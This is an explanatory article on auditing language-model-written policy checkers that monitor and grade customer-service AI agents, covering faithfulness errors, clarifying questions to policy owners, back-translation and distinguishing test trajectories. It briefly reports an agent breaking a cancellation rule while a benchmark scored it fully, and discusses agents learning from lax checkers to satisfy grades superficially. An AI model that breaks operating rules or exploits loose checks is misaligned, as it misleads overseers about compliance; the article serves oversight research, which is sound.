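# Auditing model-written policy checkers with clarifying questions, back-translation and mutation testing

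## What a model-written policy checker does and how it can be wrong

A policy checker is a program or logical formula that checks the record of an AI agent's actions against one written rule. The agents are language models connected to tools, which talk to a customer, look up an order, and then cancel or refund it. The rules come from operating policies that companies write in prose. Programmers used to translate such rules into code by hand, but language models now do much of this work. Researchers use the resulting checkers to block an agent's actions as they happen and to grade its work afterwards.

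A model-written policy checker can run without error and still enforce a different rule from the written one. A checker is *faithful* if it gives the verdict the written rule calls for on every possible record. An auditor has three main ways to assess faithfulness before anyone relies on the checker's grades: ask the policy's owner about unclear wording, translate the checker back into English and compare the result with the policy, and run the checker on records with known violations. All three depend on knowing how checkers work and where they tend to go wrong.

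### From a written rule to a checker

A checker reads a *trajectory*, the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one task. It can judge only what the trajectory contains. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives the example of a telecom rule against restoring a phone line after its contract has ended. A checker can test whether a lookup had shown the agent an ended contract. The result matches the contract's actual status only if the company's records are up to date and the agent has looked at them.

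Trajectories matter because the end result of a task can look right even when the agent broke a rule on the way. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer asked to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, a fare the policy lets customers cancel, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database matched the expected one.

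A checker for one rule has two parts. The *precondition* selects the cases the rule applies to, and the *postcondition* states what must hold in each of them. If the precondition selects nothing, the verdict is "not applicable". Otherwise it is "satisfied" or "violated". *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme to grade coding agents.

Here is a real rule from the airline domain, "Check flown status before cancelling", in the formal version by He and colleagues (with the notation slightly simplified):

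```
∀c: Cancel-Resv.  ∃c′: No-Flown.
      c′ ≺ c   ∧   c′.rid = c.rid   ∧   c′.result = true
```

In words, for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there is a call *c′* to the tool that confirms no flight has flown, such that *c′* comes before *c*, concerns the same reservation, and returned "true". The precondition is the cancellation. The postcondition has three conditions, and the five English words state only the first outright. A human reader supplies the other two without noticing, but a translator, human or machine, has to write them down.

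He and colleagues, at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, produced 24 such specifications for the airline domain and 33 for retail. A language model drafted them from the policy and the tool descriptions, and the researchers then went through the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per domain. While auditing their results, they still had to correct some specifications that misstated the policy and add missing ones.

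*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) addresses much the same problem with different source texts. It presents P2T (Policy→Tests), which extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and the US health-privacy rule. Each rule gets separate fields for its scope, conditions and exceptions, which together amount to a precondition, and for its requirement, which amounts to a postcondition. Four documents yielded 427 distinct rules, of which a model judged 59% testable. The best configuration, built on the small model GPT-5-mini, agreed closely with human annotators about which passages contain rules (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). It agreed less closely on the content of the rules. Similarity to the human versions, as scored by a model from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. Some of that gap probably reflects wording rather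 than meaning, but finding rules seems to be easier than capturing their content.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate agent instructions and policy documents into Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. A rule about the order of actions therefore needs helper code, which summarizes the earlier trajectory as flags such as "the user has confirmed this write". Part of the rule is then in the helper code, so an auditor who reads only the formula will miss it.

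In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM had models write guard code that runs just before each tool call. A guard can read the proposed call's arguments, the chat history, and the output of read-only tools. The models revised their code until it passed a type checker and a set of generated tests, or until they ran out of attempts. On 61 handwritten tests, the guards from GPT-4.1 passed 82% on average when a human had matched policy passages to tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. Current models write better code than these 2025 models, but the result shows that code can still be wrong after a good deal of automatic checking.

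### A refund rule and its draft checker

Suppose that a shop's policy reads: "Before issuing a refund of more than $200, the agent must check that the order is eligible and get the customer's confirmation." A model drafts this checker:

```python
def check_refund_rule(trajectory):
    # precondition: select every refund call above 200
    refunds = [i for i, e in enumerate(trajectory)
               if e.tool == "issue_refund" and e.args["amount"] > 200]
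    if not refunds:
        return "not applicable"

    # postcondition: an earlier check and an earlier "yes"
    for i in refunds:
        earlier = trajectory[:i]
        checked   = any(e.tool == "check_eligibility" for e in earlier)
        confirmed = any(customer_says_yes(e) for e in earlier)
        if not (checked and confirmed):
            return "violated"
    return "satisfied"
```

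Each item in the trajectory is either a message or a tool call with its result. The helper `customer_says_yes` detects messages in which the customer agrees to a refund, and this example assumes it does so correctly.

The same checker fits on one line of *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. Two operators are enough here. **G** means "always": what follows holds at every point of the trajectory. **O** means "at some earlier point". (In Huang's definition O also covers the present moment, which makes no difference here, since a refund and a check never occupy the same step.) Huang gives policy rules the general form "always, if the rule applies, then the obligation holds", and the draft checker has exactly that form:

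```
G ∀o ∀a ( (Refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200)  →  (O ∃p ∃v Check(p, v)  ∧  O Yes) )
```

Whenever the agent refunds an amount *a* of more than 200 dollars on any order *o*, an eligibility check on some order *p* must have returned some result *v* at some earlier point, and the customer must have said yes at some earlier point. The part before the arrow is the precondition, and the part after it is the postcondition.

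This formula is true even of a trajectory with no large refund, so checking it alone would count such a run as satisfying the rule. Huang therefore pairs each rule with a second formula that tests whether the rule ever applied, and the code above handles this case by returning "not applicable" early.

### Two errors and two open questions

The draft looks reasonable, and most people would probably approve it at a glance. It contains two translation errors.

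The first problem is that the draft accepts an eligibility check for a different order. If the agent checks order 16 and then refunds $250 on order 17, the draft treats the check on order 16 as sufficient. In the policy, "the order" can only mean the one the agent is about to refund.

The second is that the result of the check does not matter. If the tool returns "not eligible" and the agent issues the refund anyway, the draft still counts the check as meeting the requirement. The policy requires the agent to check *that* the order is eligible, so the tool must return "eligible" for the requirement to be met.

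Repairing both takes very little. The check must concern the same order *o*, and its result must be "eligible":

```
G ∀o ∀a ( (Refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200)  →  (O Check(o, eligible)  ∧  O Yes) )
```

The rule that He and colleagues wrote about flown flights does include these two conditions: the reservation numbers must match, and the result must be "true".

More careful translation would not settle two further problems, because the policy's wording is ambiguous and only its owner can say which reading is right. The first is whether two refunds of $150 on one order count as a refund of more than $200. The draft looks at each call separately, so it does not count them that way, but a policy owner who worries about agents splitting refunds would want to use the total. The second is whether one confirmation is enough when the customer says yes once and the agent then refunds $250 on one order and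 $300 on another. The draft accepts the one confirmation for both refunds.

| What happens | Verdict under the written rule | Verdict of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order 17 checked, result "eligible"; customer agrees; $250 refund on order 17 | satisfied | satisfied |
| No check; customer agrees; $250 refund on order 17 | violated | violated |
| Order 16 checked, result "eligible"; customer agrees; $250 refund on order 17 | violated | satisfied |
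| Order 17 checked, result "not eligible"; customer agrees; $250 refund on order 17 | violated | satisfied |
| No check, no confirmation; two $150 refunds on order 17 | depends on the owner | not applicable |
| Orders 17 and 18 checked, both "eligible"; customer agrees once; refunds of $250 and $300 | depends on the owner | satisfied |

Real policies leave the same sort of gap. One of the medical rules that Mondl and colleagues formalized requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and "obtain explicit user confirmation" before it writes to a record. According to a comment in their published code, a confirmation counts only if the user gave it in their last turn. That reading is sensible, but the description of the rule does not include this condition, and a hospital might not agree with it.

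### Classes of error

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) note that a language model translating a policy may omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. They distinguish these translation errors from ambiguity in the policy itself. For auditing, it is convenient to divide the problems into five classes.

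| Class | What it means | Example with the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule too strict | The checker flags trajectories that obey the written rule | The checker insists that the confirmation come after the eligibility check, though the policy sets no order between them |
| Rule too loose | The checker passes trajectories that break the written rule | The draft accepts a check on another order |
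| Wrong cases selected | The precondition picks out too many cases, too few, or different ones | The system stores amounts in cents, so "above 200" selects every refund above $2 |
| Condition dropped | Something that the rule requires is missing from the checker | The draft ignores the result of the check |
| Open wording settled silently | The policy allows several readings and the checker enforces one that nobody chose | The draft treats two $150 refunds as two small refunds |

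The classes overlap. The first two describe the effect on verdicts, the next two describe where in the checker the fault lies, and the last concerns the policy as much as the checker. An auditor who finds a dropped condition still has to work out how it affects verdicts. A condition missing from the postcondition makes the rule looser, as in the draft, but one missing from the precondition makes it stricter. Without the $200 threshold, for example, the checker requires a confirmation even for a $5 refund.

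Dropped conditions are easy to find in published work. The airline policy in tau2-bench sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 per passenger for a delayed one. As printed, the formula from He and colleagues accepts either amount without tying it to what happened to the flight, so an agent could pay the cancellation rate for a delay. Their retail rules on exchanging or modifying items require an earlier product lookup, and as printed a lookup of any product will do. That is the "check on any order" error again. (The printed list abbreviates some formulas, so the running code may be tighter.)

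*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for writing access rules in Cedar, gives an example of a similar error. Members of a band should be able to download the tracks of the band's new album. One natural way to formalize this gives each user a role called "band member", but that lets a member of any band download the album. The error is in the vocabulary, before anyone writes a rule. No later rule can correct it because the vocabulary has no term for which band a user belongs to.

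Vatsa and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model, translate written requirements directly into access policies, then compared the results with correct versions they had built independently. The model's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 132 of 200 cases. Access rules differ from trajectory checkers, so this figure does not transfer directly. If anything, the test was easier than real use, because the written requirements began as structured specifications and were more explicit than real company documents tend to be.

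### Why compilers and solvers find nothing wrong

Developers of these systems check the code that the model writes. Mondl and colleagues run each set of Cedar policies through a program that checks the syntax, compares the names used with the list of real tools and fields, and looks for rules that contradict each other or can never have any effect. P2T checks the form of each rule and can pass the rules to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The solver looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing. These checks are worth running because they catch invented tool names, comparisons between a number and a piece of text, and impossible conditions such as "above 200 and below 100".

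None of them catches any of the four problems in the refund checker. The code compiles and runs. Its types are correct because the amount and 200 are both numbers and the function returns one of three strings. A solver finds a trajectory that satisfies the formula in the first row of the table of trajectories above and one that violates it in the second row, so the rule can be both obeyed and broken. The rule also doesn't contradict any other rule.

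These checks can't establish faithfulness because they examine the checker by itself. Faithfulness depends on whether the checker matches an English sentence, which the compiler and the solver don't take as input. The repaired formula passes the same checks as the draft, so passing them is not evidence for one version over the other. Vatsa and colleagues write that their own checks "detect only an atom that cannot be correct", where an atom is a formal statement of a single requirement. The draft refund checker could be correct for a shop with a laxer policy, so checks of this kind would not flag it.

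AutoCedar's results show the same limit at a larger scale. AutoCedar builds a formal target from small statements, each approved by a reviewer (a person or a language model), and then uses a solver to prove that the final policy meets the target. In the experiment with 200 cases, 197 policies passed every such proof, and 178 of them matched the correct policy. The other 19 met their targets, but those targets were wrong. In 16 of the 19, the target required the policy to permit requests that the correct policy denies. In two, it ruled out requests that the correct policy permits, and in one it did both.

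A second model can compare the formula with the policy text, as in the pipelines of Mondl and colleagues and Datla and colleagues. It might well notice that the draft ignores the result of the eligibility check. But its verdict is a judgement rather than a proof, and like a human reader, it can use common sense to fill in conditions the formula is missing.

### What a wrong verdict does to a grade

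A checker's verdicts directly affect the agent's score. He and colleagues count an airline task as a success only if the agent reached the right outcome and broke none of the formalized rules. For GPT-5.4-mini with no safeguards, the share of successful tasks falls from 48% on outcomes alone to 34% with the rules included, a drop of 14 percentage points that depends entirely on the formulas.

A false "violated" verdict penalizes an agent that followed the policy. With the amounts in cents, an agent that refunds $30 without asking for confirmation fails, although the policy didn't require it to ask. If developers then train the agent on these grades, they teach it to ask for unnecessary confirmation on small refunds. An overly strict checker can also look more effective than it is. When Mondl and colleagues replayed medical trajectories from an agent that already had hand-written safeguards,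 their generated policies blocked 167 of 300. They attribute this to broader coverage, since the safeguards covered only 23 of the 88 written rules. That is plausible, but the block rate alone doesn't show whether some of the blocks came from overly strict rules.

A false "satisfied" counts a violation as compliance and hides it. Suppose that, in 100 trajectories with a refund above $200, the agent broke the rule 20 times. In eight it made no eligibility check, and in 12 it checked the wrong order or went ahead after "not eligible". The draft checker flags only the eight, so it reports 92% compliance when the true figure is 80%. A developer who reads the flagged cases will find that all eight are real violations, which makes the checker look trustworthy. An agent trained on these grades can learn that any eligibility check is enough, whatever it returns.

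Leaving aside the two open questions, the draft errs only by passing trajectories it should flag. Any trajectory that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the draft, because a check on the right order that returned "eligible" also counts as a check under the draft. Other checkers err in both directions, and their mistakes can cancel out in the total. A checker that wrongly flags ten trajectories and wrongly passes ten others reports the right compliance rate despite misclassifying twenty trajectories.

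A wrong "not applicable" is the easiest error to overlook because it removes the case from the count. If the shop's owner means the rule to cover the total refunded on an order, the checker is wrong to mark a case "not applicable" every time an agent splits a $300 refund in two, and the compliance rate for large refunds does not change.

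## Asking the policy's owner about unclear wording

The refund policy is unclear about whether two $150 refunds on one order count as a refund of more than $200, and whether one "yes" from the customer covers two refunds. If nobody asks the policy's owner, the model that drafts the checker chooses an interpretation, and people may not notice until someone disputes an agent's grade.

Asking is difficult because the auditor must first notice the unclear words, and later work the owner's answer into the checker without breaking something else. Most research on this concerns requirements for software, medical devices and robots, but the same difficulties arise with a refund policy.

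### Missing values and competing readings

A *vague* rule lacks a value that the checker needs. "The agent must issue approved refunds promptly" is vague because a checker has to compare the delay with a time limit, and the rule doesn't give one. An *ambiguous* rule has two or more definite readings. "A refund of more than $200" is ambiguous because it could mean a single refund above $200 or refunds on one order that add up to more than $200, and both readings are precise enough to program.

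*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and lists where each problem tends to occur. Vague requirements lack a time limit ("soon"), a number ("speed is high") or the logical link between two clauses. Ambiguous ones contain a word such as "it" that could refer to several things, or a phrase such as "within the next 30 seconds" that could be counted from several moments. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes vagueness by its borderline cases. A refund after two minutes is prompt and one after two weeks is not, but it is unclear whether one after two hours is prompt, so somebody has to decide on a limit.

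If a rule is vague, the auditor can ask the owner for the missing value, for example "Within how many minutes?" If a rule is ambiguous, the owner may never have noticed that it has two readings, so it is better to show them a case on which the readings differ.

Ambiguity is easy to overlook in short, plain sentences. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) reviewed the data sets used to score translations from English into temporal logic. One instruction tells a robot to "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. "First" suggests that the robot may not pass through AP2 on its way to AP1, but according to the answer key it may. Because of this kind of ambiguity, Saha and colleagues dropped 60 sentences from two of the data sets, 31% of the total. The policy "first verify the customer's identity, then open the account" is ambiguous in the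 same way, because it is unclear whether an agent breaks the rule by opening the account, verifying the customer and opening the account again.

### Finding the unclear wording

The most direct method is to have a model read the policy and list the unclear terms. Nair and Anish do this with software requirements. Their model writes a question for each term, and the system then searches the rest of the document for an answer. This saves the owner's time, because a handbook may define "refund" three pages later. If the document doesn't answer the question, the system answers it separately from three collections of Wikipedia articles of increasing breadth, which stand in for readers with different amounts of background knowledge. It flags the requirement if the answers diverge. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the method reached an average recall of 0.75, so it missed about a quarter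 of cases.

Fang and colleagues instead trained two classifiers, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, to detect vagueness and ambiguity. To create training data, they had GPT-4o make clear requirements unclear, for example by replacing a number with "high". The classifiers were right about vagueness in 91% of test cases and about ambiguity in 93%. Claude Sonnet 4, given only instructions and examples, scored 67% and 54%, and three computer science students with some training scored 79% and 72%. The test favoured the classifiers because its sentences came from the same artificial process as their training data. Real policies become unclear in ways that GPT-4o did not imitate, and today's general models are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.

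In the third method, a model formalizes the same rule several times, and a solver checks whether the results are logically equivalent. This method needs no list of suspicious words. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied it to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, with five formalizations of each. One requirement gives a temperature range for the dialysis fluid, from 33°C to 40°C. The solver found that the formalizations differed on whether they allowed exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C. Of the 64 requirements, 12 produced formalizations that were not equivalent.

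Hall and Eiers then have the model rewrite each of these requirements until all five formalizations agree, which happened in all 12 cases. A person reviews the new wording afterwards. This order is risky for a policy because agreement shows only that the new text has one reading. The model chose that reading, and a reviewer who sees a clear sentence may approve it without considering the alternative. An auditor can keep the detection step but ask the owner, instead of having the model rewrite the requirement, "Is exactly 40°C within the allowed range?"

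Sampling also misses any ambiguity that the model always resolves the same way, because all five formalizations then agree and the solver finds no difference between them. This could easily happen with the refund rule, since the tool is called `issue_refund` and "a refund" naturally becomes one call to it. Saha and colleagues, who compare formulas from two different models, acknowledge that the models can produce the same wrong formula, but they accept the risk because this was rare in their tests.

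Vague wording can also be hidden in the name of a condition. A Virginia traffic law describes aggressive driving through several kinds of conduct, such as speeding and following too closely. Saha and colleagues' system reduced the law to a formula in which the car never does `ego_aggressive_driving`. All the sampled formulas could match, yet whoever programs the condition would still have to decide what counts as aggressive. A helper function called `agent_was_polite` would hide the same problem in a customer-service checker. It therefore makes sense to combine sampling with a list of doubtful terms that includes the names of helper functions.

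Longer rules produce more disagreement between candidate translations. On a set of robot instructions averaging nine words, the four formulas that Saha and colleagues generated for each instruction were equivalent in 87% of cases. On sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, they were equivalent in only 25%. Some of those differences must be translation errors, so the auditor should reread the text before asking the owner. For example, the policy already rules out a candidate that accepts an eligibility check on order 16 for a refund on order 17.

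### From two candidates to a test case

Suppose the auditor has two candidate formalizations, *A* and *B*. A *distinguishing trajectory* is one on which they give different verdicts. To find one, a solver looks for a trajectory that satisfies this formula:

```
(A ∧ ¬B)  ∨  (¬A ∧ B)
```

The trajectory must satisfy *A* and break *B*, or the reverse. If the solver proves that no such trajectory exists, the candidates differ only in wording, and the auditor has nothing to ask the owner. For checkers written in Python, the auditor can get a similar result by generating many short trajectories and keeping those on which the verdicts differ, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the candidates are equivalent.

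For the first open refund question, the candidates differ in the precondition. In the code below, `e` is the refund call at position `i`:

```python
# reading 1: the amount of this refund
applies = e.args["amount"] > 200

# reading 2: everything refunded on this order so far
applies = sum(r.args["amount"] for r in trajectory[:i + 1]
              if r.tool == "issue_refund"
              and r.args["order"] == e.args["order"]) > 200
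```

To separate the two candidates, the solver must find refunds on one order that are each at most $200 but total more than $200, with a required step missing. It might return refunds of $200 and $0.01, since any amounts that meet these conditions are valid. The auditor can change these to $150 and $150, which an agent might realistically issue, and rerun both candidates to check that they still disagree.

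The rest of the trajectory should follow the policy. If the agent also skipped the eligibility check, an owner who rejects the case might be objecting to that. So the agent in the test case checks the order, gets the result "eligible", and skips only the customer's confirmation. A case on which both readings agree, such as a single $150 refund without confirmation, is also useful. If the owner rejects that one too, the $200 limit in the policy is not what the owner wants.

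In each case below, the agent has checked every order and the tool has returned "eligible". The owner only has to say whether the case should pass.

| Case | If it should pass | If it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds $150 on order 17 and later another $150 on order 17, without asking the customer to confirm either | The $200 limit applies to each refund | The limit applies to a total; show the next case |
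| The agent refunds $150 on order 17 and $150 on order 18, without asking the customer to confirm either | The total is per order | The total is per conversation |
| The customer agrees to a $250 refund on order 17; the agent issues it, then refunds $300 on order 18 without asking | One agreement covers later refunds | The customer must agree to each refund; show the next case |
| The agent names both refunds in one question, the customer says yes once, and the agent issues both | One answer can cover several named refunds | Each refund needs its own answer |

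Two questions have led to four cases, because the answer to one question can reveal another possible reading. The owner might also want to count refunds from earlier conversations. A checker could then apply the rule only if the trajectory contained a tool result listing those refunds.

A solver that compares formulas will miss some differences that matter. If the agent makes the two $150 refunds with a check and a confirmation, the result is "not applicable" under reading 1 and "satisfied" under reading 2, but both formulas are true. The agent has done nothing wrong under either reading, but the case counts toward the compliance rate only under reading 2. To catch this difference, the auditor has to compare the preconditions separately.

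### Letting models judge the cases

Saha and colleagues give the distinguishing trajectories to language models. Their system, NeuroSTAR, generates four candidate formulas for a requirement, using two models at two randomness settings. It converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trajectory step by step and accepts or rejects it. Subtracting automaton B from automaton A leaves the trajectories that A accepts and B rejects. NeuroSTAR subtracts in both directions for each candidate, then picks some trajectories that only this candidate accepts and some that it rejects but at least one other candidate accepts.

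Panels of models then read the requirement and vote on whether each trajectory fits it. The models that wrote the formulas receive the votes, the reasons for them and the rival formulas, and the cycle repeats until the formulas are stable and close to each other. The design relies on the idea that judging one concrete trajectory is easier than writing a formula that is right about all of them. For the same reason, "should this pass?" is a good question to ask people about a concrete trajectory.

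A panel works well when the text is unambiguous. On the two data sets from which Saha and colleagues had removed the ambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR's formulas were equivalent to the reference in 96.4% and 100% of cases, compared with 93.4% and 97.4% for the same models without voting. With the ambiguous sentences left in, NeuroSTAR scored 87.8% and 75.8%. The models still settled on a reading of those sentences, but they couldn't determine from the text which reading the answer key used, so they presumably often chose a different one.

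For a policy checker, this suggests using the panel to filter out candidates that are wrong on any sensible reading, such as the one that ignores a "not eligible" result. If the judges are divided, or give different reasons for the same vote, the case should go to the owner. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, since models trained on similar text may tend to interpret wording the same way.

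The driving-code experiment gives a rough idea of how well the method works on real rules. There was no answer key, so for each of 106 laws, human judges decided whether one trajectory that the final formula rejects really broke the law. A majority said it did in 89 cases (84%). The judges were the paper's own authors, who were told to say yes only when sure. The test can reveal formulas that are too strict but not ones that are too loose, because nobody checked the trajectories the formulas accept.

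### Keeping the number of cases small

If the owner has to judge the cases, the auditor should choose them carefully. LTLTalk, an older tool, takes the two most likely candidates, shows the user a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, then repeats the process. Each answer may remove only one candidate, so *n* candidates can require *n* − 1 answers.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, a system from Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center that looks at all the remaining candidates at once. For a trajectory *t*, let *allow*(*t*) be the number of candidates that accept it and *disallow*(*t*) the number that reject it. ARTEMIS looks for the trajectory with the largest value of

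```
min( allow(t), disallow(t) )
```

A question can be scored by the number of candidates it is certain to remove, whatever the answer. The best possible score is half of them. If every question halves the candidates, ten answers are enough to narrow about 1,000 candidates (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to one. Some sets can't be halved this way. For example, when no trajectory satisfies more than one candidate, an answer may remove only one.

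ARTEMIS also splits the requirement into fragments, and the user answers questions about each one separately. In an aviation requirement, the fragment "shall latch an autopilot pullup" had nine candidate meanings, which differed in when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts. Three short trajectories were enough to choose between them, and none included the sensor limits or the pilot's state. *nl2spec* (2023), an earlier tool, also splits a sentence into fragments, but its users correct the translation of each fragment directly, so they need to understand formulas. The owner of a refund policy probably doesn't understand them.

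The four refund cases follow the same plan. Three readings of the limit and three of the confirmation make nine combinations. The auditor can find the right one with two to four answers by treating the two phrases separately.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on requirements from five sources, including a medical ventilator and an indoor positioning system. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 answers for any requirement, whereas LTLTalk needed as many as 93. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer answers on average. A program, rather than a person, answered the questions by accepting or rejecting each trajectory according to an expert's formula, so the figures apply to someone who knows exactly what the rule means and never makes a mistake. For three of the sources, human experts listed the sensible interpretations of each requirement, including 64 for one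 ventilator requirement.

An auditor can use distinguishing trajectories only to choose among candidate formulas already on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes had to produce more than 900 candidates before one matched an expert's interpretation, and for 14% of the requirements none of 1,000 did. To measure how many answers were needed, the researchers added the experts' own formulas to the list, which an auditor would not have. If the owner's answers eliminate every candidate, the auditor knows that the correct formula is missing from the list, but a wrong candidate may also survive because no case exposed it.

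Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid this by starting from every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million. When their program compared every rival formula, it learned all 36 target formulas and needed an average of 6.2 trajectories beyond the initial ten. It needed only 2.5 more when the trajectories had to be possible in a given environment. This is a good reason to leave out cases that the shop's tools would never allow, which would also cause confusion. The formulas in this study were much simpler than the refund rule, which compares order numbers and adds up amounts, and the teacher was again a program.

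In the same experiments, the teacher could also explain a rejection in plain language, for instance by saying that a robot must deliver an object after picking it up. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Owners should therefore be able to explain why a case fails, and their reasons may also reveal a condition that no candidate contains. Mistaken answers are more dangerous in these systems, because one wrong "yes" permanently removes the right candidate. For an important rule, it is worth showing the owner a second case that tests the same reading with different details.

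### Writing questions from back-translated candidates

ClarifySTL, a system by Fang and colleagues, asks its questions in words. It translates requirements into *signal temporal logic* (STL), a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed or temperature. In STL, **G**[0,30] means "at every moment from now until 30 seconds from now", and **F**[10,150] means "at some moment between 10 and 150 seconds from now".

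The system works in two stages. In the first, a vagueness detector looks for missing information, and GPT-4o writes a question about whatever is missing. A model adds the user's answer to the requirement, and the detector checks the new version, until it finds nothing more. In the second stage, an ambiguity detector examines the completed requirement. If it finds a problem, GPT-4o formalizes the requirement several times and turns each formula back into English. Another call to the model compares these descriptions with each other and with the original, and a final call turns the differences into a question. The stage repeats until the detector finds no more problems, and then a separate model writes the formula.

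Translating the candidate formulas back into English before comparing them leads to much better questions. Three graduate students with experience in STL judged whether each question picked out the part of the requirement that was really ambiguous. With GPT-4o, 94.6% of the questions from back-translations did, compared with 67.1% when the model compared the formulas directly and 45.6% when it was just told to ask about ambiguities. The students also rated 90.6% of the questions from back-translations as clear. For vagueness, 92.6% of the questions were on target and 89.3% were clear. Three candidate formulas were enough for good questions, and adding more eventually made the questions worse.

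ClarifySTL also provides the best evidence on what happens when people answer clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues recruited ten graduate students and researchers, all with at least three years' experience writing STL, and three of them answered the questions on each unclear requirement. The final formulas were correct in 91.5% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the data set and the type of problem. General models that asked their own questions and wrote their own formulas were correct in 58% to 82% of cases.

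On the full test sets, which consist mostly of clear requirements, the gains were smaller. The standard measure there is formula accuracy, the share of symbols in the reference formula that the generated formula has in the same position. ClarifySTL scored 67.1% on one data set and 70.7% on the other, 14.3 and 13.5 percentage points above the previous best system. The gains reported in the paper's abstract are somewhat smaller than those in its results table. Removing either of ClarifySTL's two stages lowered its score on the first data set to about 54%.

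Matching symbols is a poor test of meaning, because two equivalent formulas can look quite different and one wrong number can spoil a formula that otherwise matches. Fang and colleagues therefore also generated sample signals and checked whether each formula gave the same verdict as the reference. The verdicts matched for 82.7% of the signals on one data set and 84.9% on the other, up from 70.3% and 73.6% for the previous system.

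### A clear sentence and a wrong formula

The example that Fang and colleagues use to explain ClarifySTL shows how errors can survive clarification. The original requirement concerns two signals. If *x₁* rises above 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, *x₂* should decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much *x₂* should decrease, and the user says 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin the first time *x₁* exceeds 0.2. The new wording includes both answers, and the system produces this formula:

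```
F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2)  →  G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)
```

Under the paper's definitions, each operator counts time from the moment it is evaluated, and here both sides of the arrow are evaluated at time zero. The formula therefore means that if *x₁* exceeds 0.2 at any point between 10 and 150 seconds, *x₂* must be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the recording. Those 30 seconds may end long before *x₁* exceeds 0.2. The formula also requires *x₂* to be below 0.5, whereas the user wanted it to fall by 0.5.

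Two recordings in which *x₁* first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds show the problem. In one, *x₂* stays at 0.4 for the first 30 seconds and then rises steadily until the end. The formula accepts this recording even though *x₂* never decreases. In the other, *x₂* stays at 2.0 until *x₁* crosses the threshold and then falls steadily to 1.5 over the next 30 seconds. The formula rejects it, although this is exactly the behavior the user asked for.

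A correct formula would put the 30-second condition inside the part that finds the crossing, so that the 30 seconds are counted from the crossing. It would also need an extra signal for the change in *x₂*, because the basic conditions in this logic compare values at a single moment. The question about timing was good and the answer was clear, but the model that wrote the formula did not include the answer in it.

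### When questions make the result worse

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) measured how often the translation preserves answers. They used Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks. For each task, a model has to turn an English description into a precondition (which inputs a program must handle) and a postcondition (what its output must be like) in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A result counts only if it compiles and passes the benchmark's tests of its meaning.

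In the experiment, a questioning model read the description and could ask up to three or ten questions. It then wrote a fuller description in English, which a second model, the formalizer, translated into Lean. A model playing the developer answered the questions. It could see the reference solution and the tests, but had to reply in at most three sentences without giving away any code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked and answered the questions throughout, and only the formalizer changed.

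| Formalizer | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | 95% interval for the change (3; 10), in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0.0 to +12.7; 0.0 to +12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% | −0.5 to +10.1; −1.1 to +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% | −5.8 to +6.9; −10.6 to +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% | −10.1 to +4.8; −12.2 to +3.7 |

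The best result is a gain of 6.3 percentage points, or 12 tasks, with GPT-5.6. When Sonnet 4.6 did everything, it solved five fewer tasks with three questions and eight fewer with ten. The intervals are wide, and even the best gain is only borderline statistically significant. The losses could also be due to chance. The experiment does show that asking a developer who knows the right answer does not guarantee an improvement.

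With GPT-5.6 and up to three questions, 24 tasks went from wrong to right and 12 went from right to wrong. An auditor who updates a checker after talking to the owner should therefore test the parts that were right before as well as the part that changed.

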